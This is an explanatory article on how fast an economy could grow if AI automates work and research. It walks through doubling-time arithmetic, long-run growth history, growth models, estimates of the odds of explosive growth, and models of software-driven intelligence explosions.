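# How fast an economy could grow once AI does the work, and how people and institutions would cope with the pace

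## What counts as fast growth, and how fast have economies grown before?

Economists call growth explosive when it reaches roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the rate of rich countries today. No large economy has ever sustained that pace. The idea is getting attention because AI systems have begun to do scientific and economic work that only people could do before, and some of the people who build them expect economic growth to speed up as a result. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect several such forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would still be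 at least double the American norm.

Who is right about how fast an economy could grow with AI depends on how research, factories and labour markets work. How people and institutions would cope is a separate question, since they might have to adjust in a few years to changes that used to take generations. Discussions of both questions rely on simple arithmetic and on a historical record that is much better for the last two centuries than for the century before them.

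### Rates, levels and doubling times

The usual measure for growth is real GDP per person, which is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. Dividing by population matters because a country's economy can grow by adding people without anyone getting richer, which is roughly what happened for most of history.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more workers and more capital do not explain. Suppose hours of work rise by 1 percent and the stock of machines and buildings by 3 percent, and that workers earn two thirds of national income and owners of capital earn the rest. Weighted by their shares of income, the extra inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth. If output rose by 3 percent, TFP growth was the remaining 1.3 points. Economists interpret that remainder as better technology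 and better organisation, though it also includes any measurement error.

Frontier growth comes from new technology in the richest economies, while catch-up growth comes from adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Copying technology is quicker than inventing it, so rapid catch-up growth is weak evidence of how fast the richest economies can grow.

An economy that grows at a constant rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

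| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times | about 1.1 billion times |

It is hard to say what people would buy in an economy 2,620 times the size of today's, and the lower rows reach such sizes quickly. Moll and Imas therefore advise thinking in levels first, which means deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. For people to be twice as rich by then, growth must average 4.7 percent a year. For them to be ten times as rich, it must average 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich. If growth stayed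 at 2 percent for the first five years, a doubling by year 15 would need about 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten. These figures show how large a change a forecast of 15 percent growth implies, but they don't rule out very fast growth, and Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows it.

Authors define explosive growth differently. Tom Davidson, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets the threshold at more than 30 percent a year for gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. In Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, 30 percent is the "strict bar" and 20 percent is already a remarkable result. The thresholds differ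 partly because people multiply different growth rates by ten. Income per person in the United States grows by about 2 percent a year, which gives 20. Total world output, which also reflects population growth, has lately grown by between 3 and 4 percent a year, which gives 30 or more. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, though growth below that limit could still be the fastest in the country's history.

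Some theorists use the word for a growth rate that keeps rising without limit, so a steady 30 percent would not qualify even if it lasted for ever. A singularity is more extreme. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the term for growth that makes output in the model infinite by a definite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a model that predicts a singularity must stop being accurate at some point before that date.

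### Two percent at the frontier, ten percent behind it

US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which compounds to nearly a twentyfold rise. Timothy Taylor, discussing Jones's graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that the Great Depression and the wartime rebound are easy to see, but a 2 percent line still describes the average well. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during this period without changing the trend. Over a longer period the figure is slightly lower, with Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, giving 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

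Growth in recent decades looks, if anything, slower. Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) reports that US productivity growth fell sharply in the 1970s and has had one short revival since, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour rose by about 3 percent a year. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected computing to speed up growth across the whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checks that forecast and finds growth above 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, on the rebound from the pandemic.

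Countries behind the frontier have grown much faster. Japan in the 1960s, South Korea in the decades after and China from the 1980s until about 2010 all had long stretches of growth near 10 percent a year, enough to transform daily life within a generation. Tamay Besiroglu, arguing that explosive growth is plausible, cites this kind of double-digit catch-up growth as a precedent in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*. These cases show that a society can build factories, cities and schools at that speed. But these economies were importing methods that others had already developed, and their growth slowed as they ran short of things to copy. Thirty percent a year would be three times their best pace. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls that rate unprecedented even for a country catching up, and an economy at the frontier would have to reach it without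 more advanced economies to learn from.

### Has growth been speeding up for ten thousand years?

Two centuries is a short sample. World output once took centuries to double and has recently taken 20 to 25 years, according to rough figures in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point. Several authors think it has been speeding up nearly all along, and that the steady 2 percent rate is the anomaly.

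The best-known version is in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people means more potential inventors, and for most of history better technology led to more people, so in Kremer's model the growth rate of population rises in proportion to its size. The historical estimates fit this surprisingly well. Around 10,000 BC the world had some 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. In 1960 it had 3 billion, and the population was growing by 2 percent a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

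Roodman writes the general pattern as growth rate = s × y^B, where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. With B at zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. Kremer's model has B equal to one. Any B above zero produces a singularity, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, and an endless run of such doublings adds up to a finite number of years. Roodman's estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and if it continued to follow this rule, it would become infinite around 2060.

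In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke but were more serious about the curve.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, makes a more careful calculation by adding random shocks to the curve, so that a plague or a lucky invention shifts everything after it, and running 10,000 simulated histories. Actual world output, which rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the model gives a median date of 2047 for it, give or take 16 years, and a one in 10^69 chance that it never happens. That chance is suspiciously small, and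 Roodman notes that it leaves out any doubt about whether the equation itself is right. Roodman draws the looser conclusion that the human economy tends towards instability and could shoot up or collapse.

Roodman fits a smooth curve to past growth, whereas the economist Robin Hanson divides it into separate exponential phases, with a jump in the growth rate between them. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes a hunting economy that doubled every 224,000 years, a farming economy that doubled every 909 years, and an industrial economy that is still settling towards a doubling time of about six years. If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later popular account, starts from today's doubling time of about 15 years and past jumps of 60 to 250 times, and arrives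 at a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by jumps of that size gives three weeks to three months. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the whole extrapolation rests on two or three earlier jumps. Hanson's preferred model also produced two sample dates for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, and both had passed when the paper came out.

### Objections to the long curve

The data for ancient economies are very poor. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. The different datasets also share sources, so they can't be used to check one another. DeLong (1998) based a history of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's series, replacing only the oldest entries. According to What We Owe the Future's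 *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's rival estimates for the years before 1500 rely heavily on the same 1978 population atlas that Kremer used. The atlas's compilers, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, wrote that they hadn't just pulled numbers out of the sky, or at least "not often." Because most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, estimates of early output are largely population guesses multiplied by a constant.

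Garfinkel also argues that, although growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, a one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well as a long smooth acceleration. Roodman's own test lends this some support, because his smooth curve underpredicts output in the 19th century. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 falls above the 90th percentile, even when the model is fitted to data from the years before each date.

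Defenders of the single curve accept some of this criticism. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees in a reply under Garfinkel's post, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, since a 50% error in the starting population would be enough to upset the trend. But he thinks a series of separate exponentials fits the better data after 1500 badly, and it needs more adjustable numbers than a single curve. Roodman, in the same discussion, grants that growth may come in episodes and that the episodes may all be over. Still, whether past growth was smooth or stepped settles less about future growth than it seems to, because another jump could follow earlier ones, and Hanson's series of jumps implies that the next would bring faster growth than most AI forecasters propose.

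The slowdown since the 1960s is harder to explain away, because the data are good. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The last four points in Roodman's test, all since 1990, are low, meaning that the world economy has grown more slowly and more steadily than its earlier history would predict. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* dates the slowdown to 1960. Roodman replies that nobody has a good theory of why growth in the most advanced economies should be constant either. Textbook models assume steady growth rather than explain it. Population growth is the most natural candidate for a steadying force, but in the United States it fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s while income per person kept rising at about the same rate. So the last two centuries could be a pause in the acceleration. If it ended because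 richer people had fewer children, and so fewer future inventors, it could in principle resume once machines do the inventing.

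## Why might AI make growth itself speed up?

On the standard account, growth in the richest countries stays slow because workers are the one important input that investment can't multiply. An economy can keep building machines, but eventually it has too few people to run them. AI could remove that limit by doing the work itself. How much faster growth would then be depends on which work AI takes over, because automating the production of goods affects growth differently from automating the search for new ideas.

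### Why saving runs out

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 shows the limit at its simplest. Output depends on technology, capital and workers:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how much capital contributes to output. Economists usually set it near one third, roughly the share of income that goes to owners of capital. With that value, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, since most of the new machines have nobody to operate them.

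Suppose that each year people invest a fraction s = 25 percent of output in new capital, and a fraction δ = 5 percent of existing capital wears out. While capital is scarce, investment exceeds wear and the capital stock grows. But output rises more slowly than the capital stock, so investment also grows more slowly than wear. Once capital is worth five years of output, replacing the worn-out 5 percent takes the entire 25 percent of output that people invest, and growth stops. If people invested 50 percent instead, output would end up about 41 percent higher, but it would still stop growing.

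Only better technology keeps growth going in this model. If A improves by g percent a year, output per worker grows by g/(1−α) percent, which is more than g because a more productive economy also invests more. With α at one third, technology growth of 1.33 percent a year raises output per worker by the familiar 2 percent. The model doesn't explain where the 1.33 percent comes from.

### When machines do all the work

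Now let machines do every job. The exponent α becomes one, workers drop out of the formula, and output is simply Y = A × K. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, interpret A in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Twice as many machines now make twice as much, so returns no longer diminish, and the economy grows at a rate of

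s × A − δ

With saving at 25 percent and depreciation at 5 percent, the economy grows by about 3 percent a year if capital produces a third of its own value annually, and by 20 percent if it produces its full value. Reaching 30 percent at the same saving rate would require capital to produce its own value in under nine months.

So full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, and the country produces a little under $30 trillion a year, so the ratio of output to capital is about 0.4. With that ratio, the formula gives growth of only 5 percent. But today's ratio is a poor guide to A. It could be too high, because workers help produce today's output, or too low, because much of today's capital consists of things like houses, which don't build anything.

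If the level of technology, A, stays fixed, growth is faster than before but constant. If technology keeps improving, growth accelerates, because each improvement lets the machines copy themselves faster. For example, if A starts at one and rises by 2 percent a year, growth begins at 22 percent and reaches 47 percent after 35 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, or singularity, output becomes infinite by a finite date.

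People might spend the proceeds instead of reinvesting them. Trammell and Korinek point out that very high returns could push saving up or down, and that income would shift towards owners of capital, who tend to save more than wage earners. They find that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade off present and future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration while A keeps rising.

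The same model gives fast growth under weaker conditions. Capital can multiply if machines can build machines, even if people still have to help make everything that consumers buy. If capital grew at 20 percent a year and α were one third in consumer industries, consumption would grow by nearly 7 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, because it requires workers and machines to be substitutable to exactly the right degree. AI also doesn't have to become very cheap. If a machine can do a job, steadily rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, however high its price.

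Natural resources would still be scarce under full automation. They earn less than 5 percent of income today, according to Trammell and Korinek, and that share is not clearly rising. If it stayed at 5 percent, full automation would raise α to 0.95 instead of one. Some diminishing returns would remain, and growth would settle at a constant g/(1−0.95), or twenty times the rate of technological progress. The 1.33 percent technological progress that produces 2 percent growth in the Solow model would then produce about 27 percent growth, roughly thirteen times as fast. Growth would be slower if resources became scarcer.

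### Where ideas come from

All of this takes technology as given, but much of the excitement about AI concerns research. Ideas differ from machines because everyone can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once. If a country doubled all its factories and workers, output would double using existing ideas alone. If the additional people also discovered something, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

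Jones describes the discovery of ideas with a short formula, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ equals one if twice as many researchers find twice as much, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder each further improvement is to find.

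Economists estimate β by comparing research effort with the progress that followed. With λ set to one, Jones gives a β of about 3 for the whole American economy, based on joint work with Nicholas Bloom and others. Each doubling of productivity then means that keeping growth at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers. Computer chips have a β of only about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density needs about 15 percent more research. These increases compound, and keeping chip density doubling every two years eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

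If ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Lasting growth needs ever more researchers, and in the long run technology grows at λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. This theory is called "semi-endogenous" growth because the economy generates its own ideas but depends on population growth to sustain the supply. With λ/β at one third and population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person rises by only 0.3 percent a year.

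American growth has been much faster than that, and Jones attributes only about a fifth of it since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research, and better matching of people to jobs, none of which can continue forever. Using the world's plentiful untapped talent would also raise growth only temporarily. Seven times as many researchers would eventually make people about 91 percent richer, but growth would then return to its old rate.

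### A loop through births and a loop through machines

For most of history, more output fed more people, who supplied more ideas. Kremer tested this on societies that had no technological contact with one another. As expected if people are the source of ideas, those with larger starting populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This evidence doesn't depend on a single long series of doubtful data for the whole world.

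The loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children each in 2015–2020, and a stable population needs a little over two. More output now buys more schooling and nicer houses but not more people. Jones argues that if the number of researchers keeps shrinking, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling and living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. He calls this outcome the "Empty Planet." On this theory, we can't assume that 2 percent growth would continue without AI.

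AI researchers would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Output pays for chips and electricity, the chips run more AI researchers, and their ideas raise output. This loop would run much faster than the old one, which depended on children growing up. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is a large assumption. The computing power of those chips had been doubling about every ten months.

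Whether the loop accelerates or fizzles out depends on two opposing effects. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Once investment has caught up, output is 1/(1−α) percent higher, and the economy can afford that many more AI researchers. But the next improvement is now harder to find, so just keeping growth steady takes more research. If AI does all the research, growth speeds up when

λ/(1−α) > β

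Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. With production as it is today (α = 1/3), a 1 percent improvement allows 1.5 percent more research, but steady growth requires 3 percent more. AI that took over only research would therefore cause a burst of progress that then slowed. If machines also did enough of the production to raise α to 0.8, the same improvement would allow 5 percent more research, and growth would accelerate. If machines did all the production, α would be 1 and growth would accelerate for any β. With these values of λ and β, the tipping point is an α of 2/3, though it varies considerably with the estimates used for research.

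Trammell and Korinek find that, with a growing population, even AI that did only research would permanently raise long-run growth, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. That increase is small, but they also suspect that such AI would speed up the automation of everything else.

### Routes to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues show that growth can accelerate without limit even when machines do only part of the work. In one version of their model, if machines do half of production tasks and half of research tasks, output grows toward infinity as long as β is below one. With β at 3, automating half of each kind of task is far from enough. The published proof of the general result contained a mistake, which Trammell found and repaired.

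This version also fits the historical record poorly. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, in laboratories as well as factories, so it implies that the growth rate and capital's share of income should both have risen. Jones acknowledges that neither did for most of the 20th century. One explanation is that the tasks left to people are weak links, which limit total output however cheaply the other tasks can be done. In that case, partial automation raises growth much less than the formula implies, and only something close to full automation would make growth explode.

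A model can predict ordinary growth for decades before it reaches a singularity, the point at which technology becomes infinite. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the growth rate by 0.5 percent of its current level, and growth starts at 2 percent a year. Growth takes 50 years to reach 4 percent and 90 years to reach 20 percent, and technology becomes infinite only ten years after that. This is one reason why slow growth today is weak evidence against the theory that growth is accelerating this way, and why the theory is hard to test. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that such equations give a single date without showing how uncertain it is, or how early an observer could tell acceleration from ordinary exponential growth.

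Some economists and AI researchers expect the explosion to begin inside AI research, before it reaches the wider economy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software therefore lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Even with no new chips, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. That condition fails for the American economy as a whole but may hold for software. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has halved roughly every year, which amounts to a doubling of efficiency, while the number of AI researchers has grown a bit more slowly. For chips, λ/β may be as high as 5.

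Trammell and Korinek offer further reasons to think AI would be more productive at research than people. A lab can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a growing human workforce has to draw on less talented people. A large research budget can also pay for one big integrated system instead of thousands of separate brains that communicate slowly. On the other hand, useful discoveries may depend on information that only real economic activity produces, such as how a new material performs in use. If so, a shortage of that information would limit even ten million AI researchers as capable as Einstein.

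To speed up growth, highly capable software would also have to change the physical economy. Aghion and colleagues model an AI that improves itself at cognitive tasks until its intelligence explodes. Output also explodes if the AI can find ways to make physical work vastly more productive. If nature firmly limits those gains, the effect on output could be modest.

Runaway growth might not require research. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), economic activity generates data, the data let machines take over more tasks, and a larger stock of machines generates data faster. Ordinary investment then leads to full automation and infinite output in finite time.

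### What could stop the loop

The most basic objection is that AI may improve the search for ideas without adding to the ideas there are to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing: AI could fix a problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond." Part of the difficulty does come from human limits, since scientists need more and more years to learn what is already known, and an AI might absorb it quickly. Nobody knows how much of β comes from human limits and how much from nature, and the estimates from past research can't separate the two.

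New ideas might also run out. Jones notes that if there is a best possible technology, an economy on a singularity path would reach it in finite time, and A would stop rising. Growth would then settle at the fully automated economy's constant rate, s × A − δ, which could still be very fast because A would be at its maximum.

Other growth theories are less favourable to the research loop. The number of researchers has risen enormously while the growth rate has stayed flat. Semi-endogenous theory attributes this to ideas getting harder to find, but Trammell and Korinek describe two other explanations. Research may consist of steps that have to happen one after another, so beyond some point extra researchers add almost nothing. Or the limit may be commercial, because a company invests in a new product only if it expects to profit before a rival replaces it. If inventions kept arriving too quickly,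 nobody could earn back the cost of making one. Under either theory, AI researchers might not raise long-run growth much. But these are mainly objections to the research loop, and a fully automated economy could still grow quickly by copying its machines.

### The case for even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu combine these arguments and try to quantify them, relying most on the loop through ideas. Their condition for explosive growth is the same as the inequality above, and they use their estimate of research returns to put the tipping point at 0.68. They think full automation would easily exceed it, because doubling every physical input should roughly double output.

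Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which at the hardware prices of the time puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output in AI workers and other capital would then grow by 30 percent a year. If brains do ten times as much computation, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that hardware hardly wears out. If 30 percent of the hardware needed replacing each year, the required saving rate would double to about 40 percent.

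The third argument is that even a one-off gain counts as explosive growth if it comes quickly enough. In one example, AI does nine tenths of all tasks and output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30 percent a year if that rise took 17 years, but less than 10 percent if it took 50.

Against these they set nine objections, and they judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

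| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to be global and last for decades |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold |
| Automation takes too long | 10–33% | Delays beyond 30 to 40 years look implausible |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of essential tasks |
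| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors in GDP have been small |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | Output could still rise enormously in other areas |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed growth up | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from them |

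Overall, they judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33 to 66 percent, if AI can do nearly all work. They call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. Elsewhere they give similar odds without assuming that AI can do nearly all work. The paper's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their plain-language summary, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". They can consistently hold both views only if they are fairly confident that such AI will arrive this century.

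Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict is also more optimistic than the table suggests. Taking the middle of each range and treating the nine objections as independent gives only about a 24 percent chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Their estimate is higher because they think the objections would tend to hold or fail together, since AI powerful enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. That is plausible for energy shortages or slow research, where cleverness helps, but less obvious for regulation, since governments might restrict AI more tightly as it became more powerful.

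## How much work would AI have to automate for growth to explode?

Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds assume AI that can do nearly all work, but growth might explode with much less automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising on its own, whatever its level. With their preferred estimates, this would happen if AI did only about 13 percent of the tasks in each part of the economy. The low threshold depends mostly on how easily chips have improved in the past. The estimate for AI software is right on the border between progress that speeds up and progress that fizzles out.

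### Self-improvement without an explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway AI in 1965. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

But a machine can keep improving itself without exploding if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. If research effort never changed, software would improve at the rate

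dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is the speed at which S rises, in suitable units, and β measures diminishing returns to research, as before. Software's percentage growth rate is S^(−β), which falls as S rises if β is above zero. With Good's machine, software grows faster, because better software also means more AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to S, so the percentage growth rate becomes S^(1−β).

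Now the outcome depends on whether β is above or below one. Suppose the first doubling of S takes a year. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and S becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. If β is 1, every doubling takes a year. If β is 2, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, then eight. The machine improves itself in all three cases, but growth explodes only when β is 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good and adds that a shortage of another input, such as chips or data, could also stop the process.

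### Adding chips and money

The amount of AI labour a lab has depends on its effective computing power, which is the quality of its software times the quality of its chips times the number of chips. AI can do research on both software and chips, and progress in either field gives both more AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research in both fields and β is 1.5 in each. Progress in either field alone would gradually die out. But if effective computing power rises by 1 percent, both fields get 1 percent more research, enough to sustain software and chips that are each 0.67 percent better. Together these raise effective computing power by 1.33 percent, more than the original 1 percent, so progress accelerates.

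Money adds another loop, since AI that raises output also raises the amount people can spend on chips. With all the loops included, growth explodes when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware (chip) research, and fA in all other research. βS, βH and βA measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research. As before, α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is the labour share, here about 0.6.

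Each term is the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in effective computing power eventually raises computing power again through one route. The software and chip terms work as in the example, except that AI may do only part of the research. In production, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by (1−α)fY percent at first, and by fY percent once people have also invested in more ordinary machines. Chip purchases rise in proportion to output. Other research also works through output, by making the whole economy more productive.

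| Where AI does the work | β | Value of the term if AI did all of it | Share AI must exceed if it did nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services (fY) | – | 1 | 100% |
| Software research (fS) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research (fH) | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| Other research (fA) | 3.1 | 0.54 | Not enough even at 100% |

The four terms add up to 7.54 under full automation, so growth explodes if AI does more than 1/7.54, or 13 percent, of the tasks in every area. If AI worked only on software and chip research, it would have to do 17 percent of the tasks in both. If it worked only on chip research, it would have to do 20 percent. Fully automating software research alone would only just reach the threshold, and growth would be steady rather than accelerating.

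Chip research contributes two thirds of the total. Its βH of 0.2 comes from decades in which engineers kept making transistors smaller, and chips may not stay that easy to improve. If βH were 1, the same as for software, the 13 percent threshold would rise to 28 percent. To reach the threshold through chip research alone, AI would then have to do all of that research instead of a fifth of it.

These thresholds seem low, given that chip engineers handed much of their design work, arguably more than a fifth of it, to software decades ago and growth did not explode. One possible explanation is that growth does eventually accelerate past the threshold, but in an economy barely past it, the acceleration would be too slow for anyone to notice. In a model of chip research alone, with the number of human researchers fixed and chip performance doubling in the first two years, if AI did a quarter of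 the work, each doubling would take 97 percent as long as the last, and the singularity would be 59 years away. If AI did all of the work, the singularity would come in under five years.

### A singularity in six years?

To estimate when growth could explode, Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that tasks AI cannot easily take over do not change this result, as long as automation advances fast enough.

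With the estimates above, the terms in this scenario add up to about 1.33. Software research contributes 1, and the 5 percent elsewhere contributes the rest, three quarters of it through better chips. So a small amount of automation outside software turns steady growth into an explosion. But if βS were 1.5 or more, the software term would be 0.67 or less, the total would no longer exceed one, and there would be no singularity.

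The end of the simulated path is also physically implausible. In these equations, better AI speeds up research instantly. In practice, a lab has to train a model, put it to work and then train the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, even a minute, only a limited number of cycles can take place before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, however large, so no singularity can occur.

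Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let it make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because the length of each cycle shrinks toward zero. In reality, an AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process could take decades.

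Ord therefore expects that, if AI research takes off, progress would speed up while AI was replacing slow human steps, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. Even without a singularity, if AI made research run ten times as fast, labs would get a decade of progress every year.

### Can software explode by itself?

A software-only explosion would be the quickest kind because it needs no new chips or factories. Researchers who study it usually estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If that number is more than one, fully automated software research accelerates. The number equals 1/β when doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery.

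*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put the return at 1.2, which favours an explosion, but with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other estimates are 0.83 from chess programs, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The range matters more than the central figure. If software took a year to double at first, it would become infinite after about nine years with a return of 1.2, and after two and a half years with a return of 3.6. With a return of 0.4, the second doubling would take almost three years and the third about eight.

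Tadepalli also thinks the usual calculation is too simple, because it treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given chip. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. The tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research until AI can do them too, but labs that spread the same chips over more tasks gain no additional AI labour unless efficiency also improves.

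Capability seems to be improving fast enough. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length has been doubling every four to seven months. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. Excluding progress that came from bigger computers, capability is improving at more than three times the required rate.

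Efficiency is a much closer call. It has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce at leading labs about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli draws random values for all the inputs 200,000 times, and software explodes in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too poor. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Essentially none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

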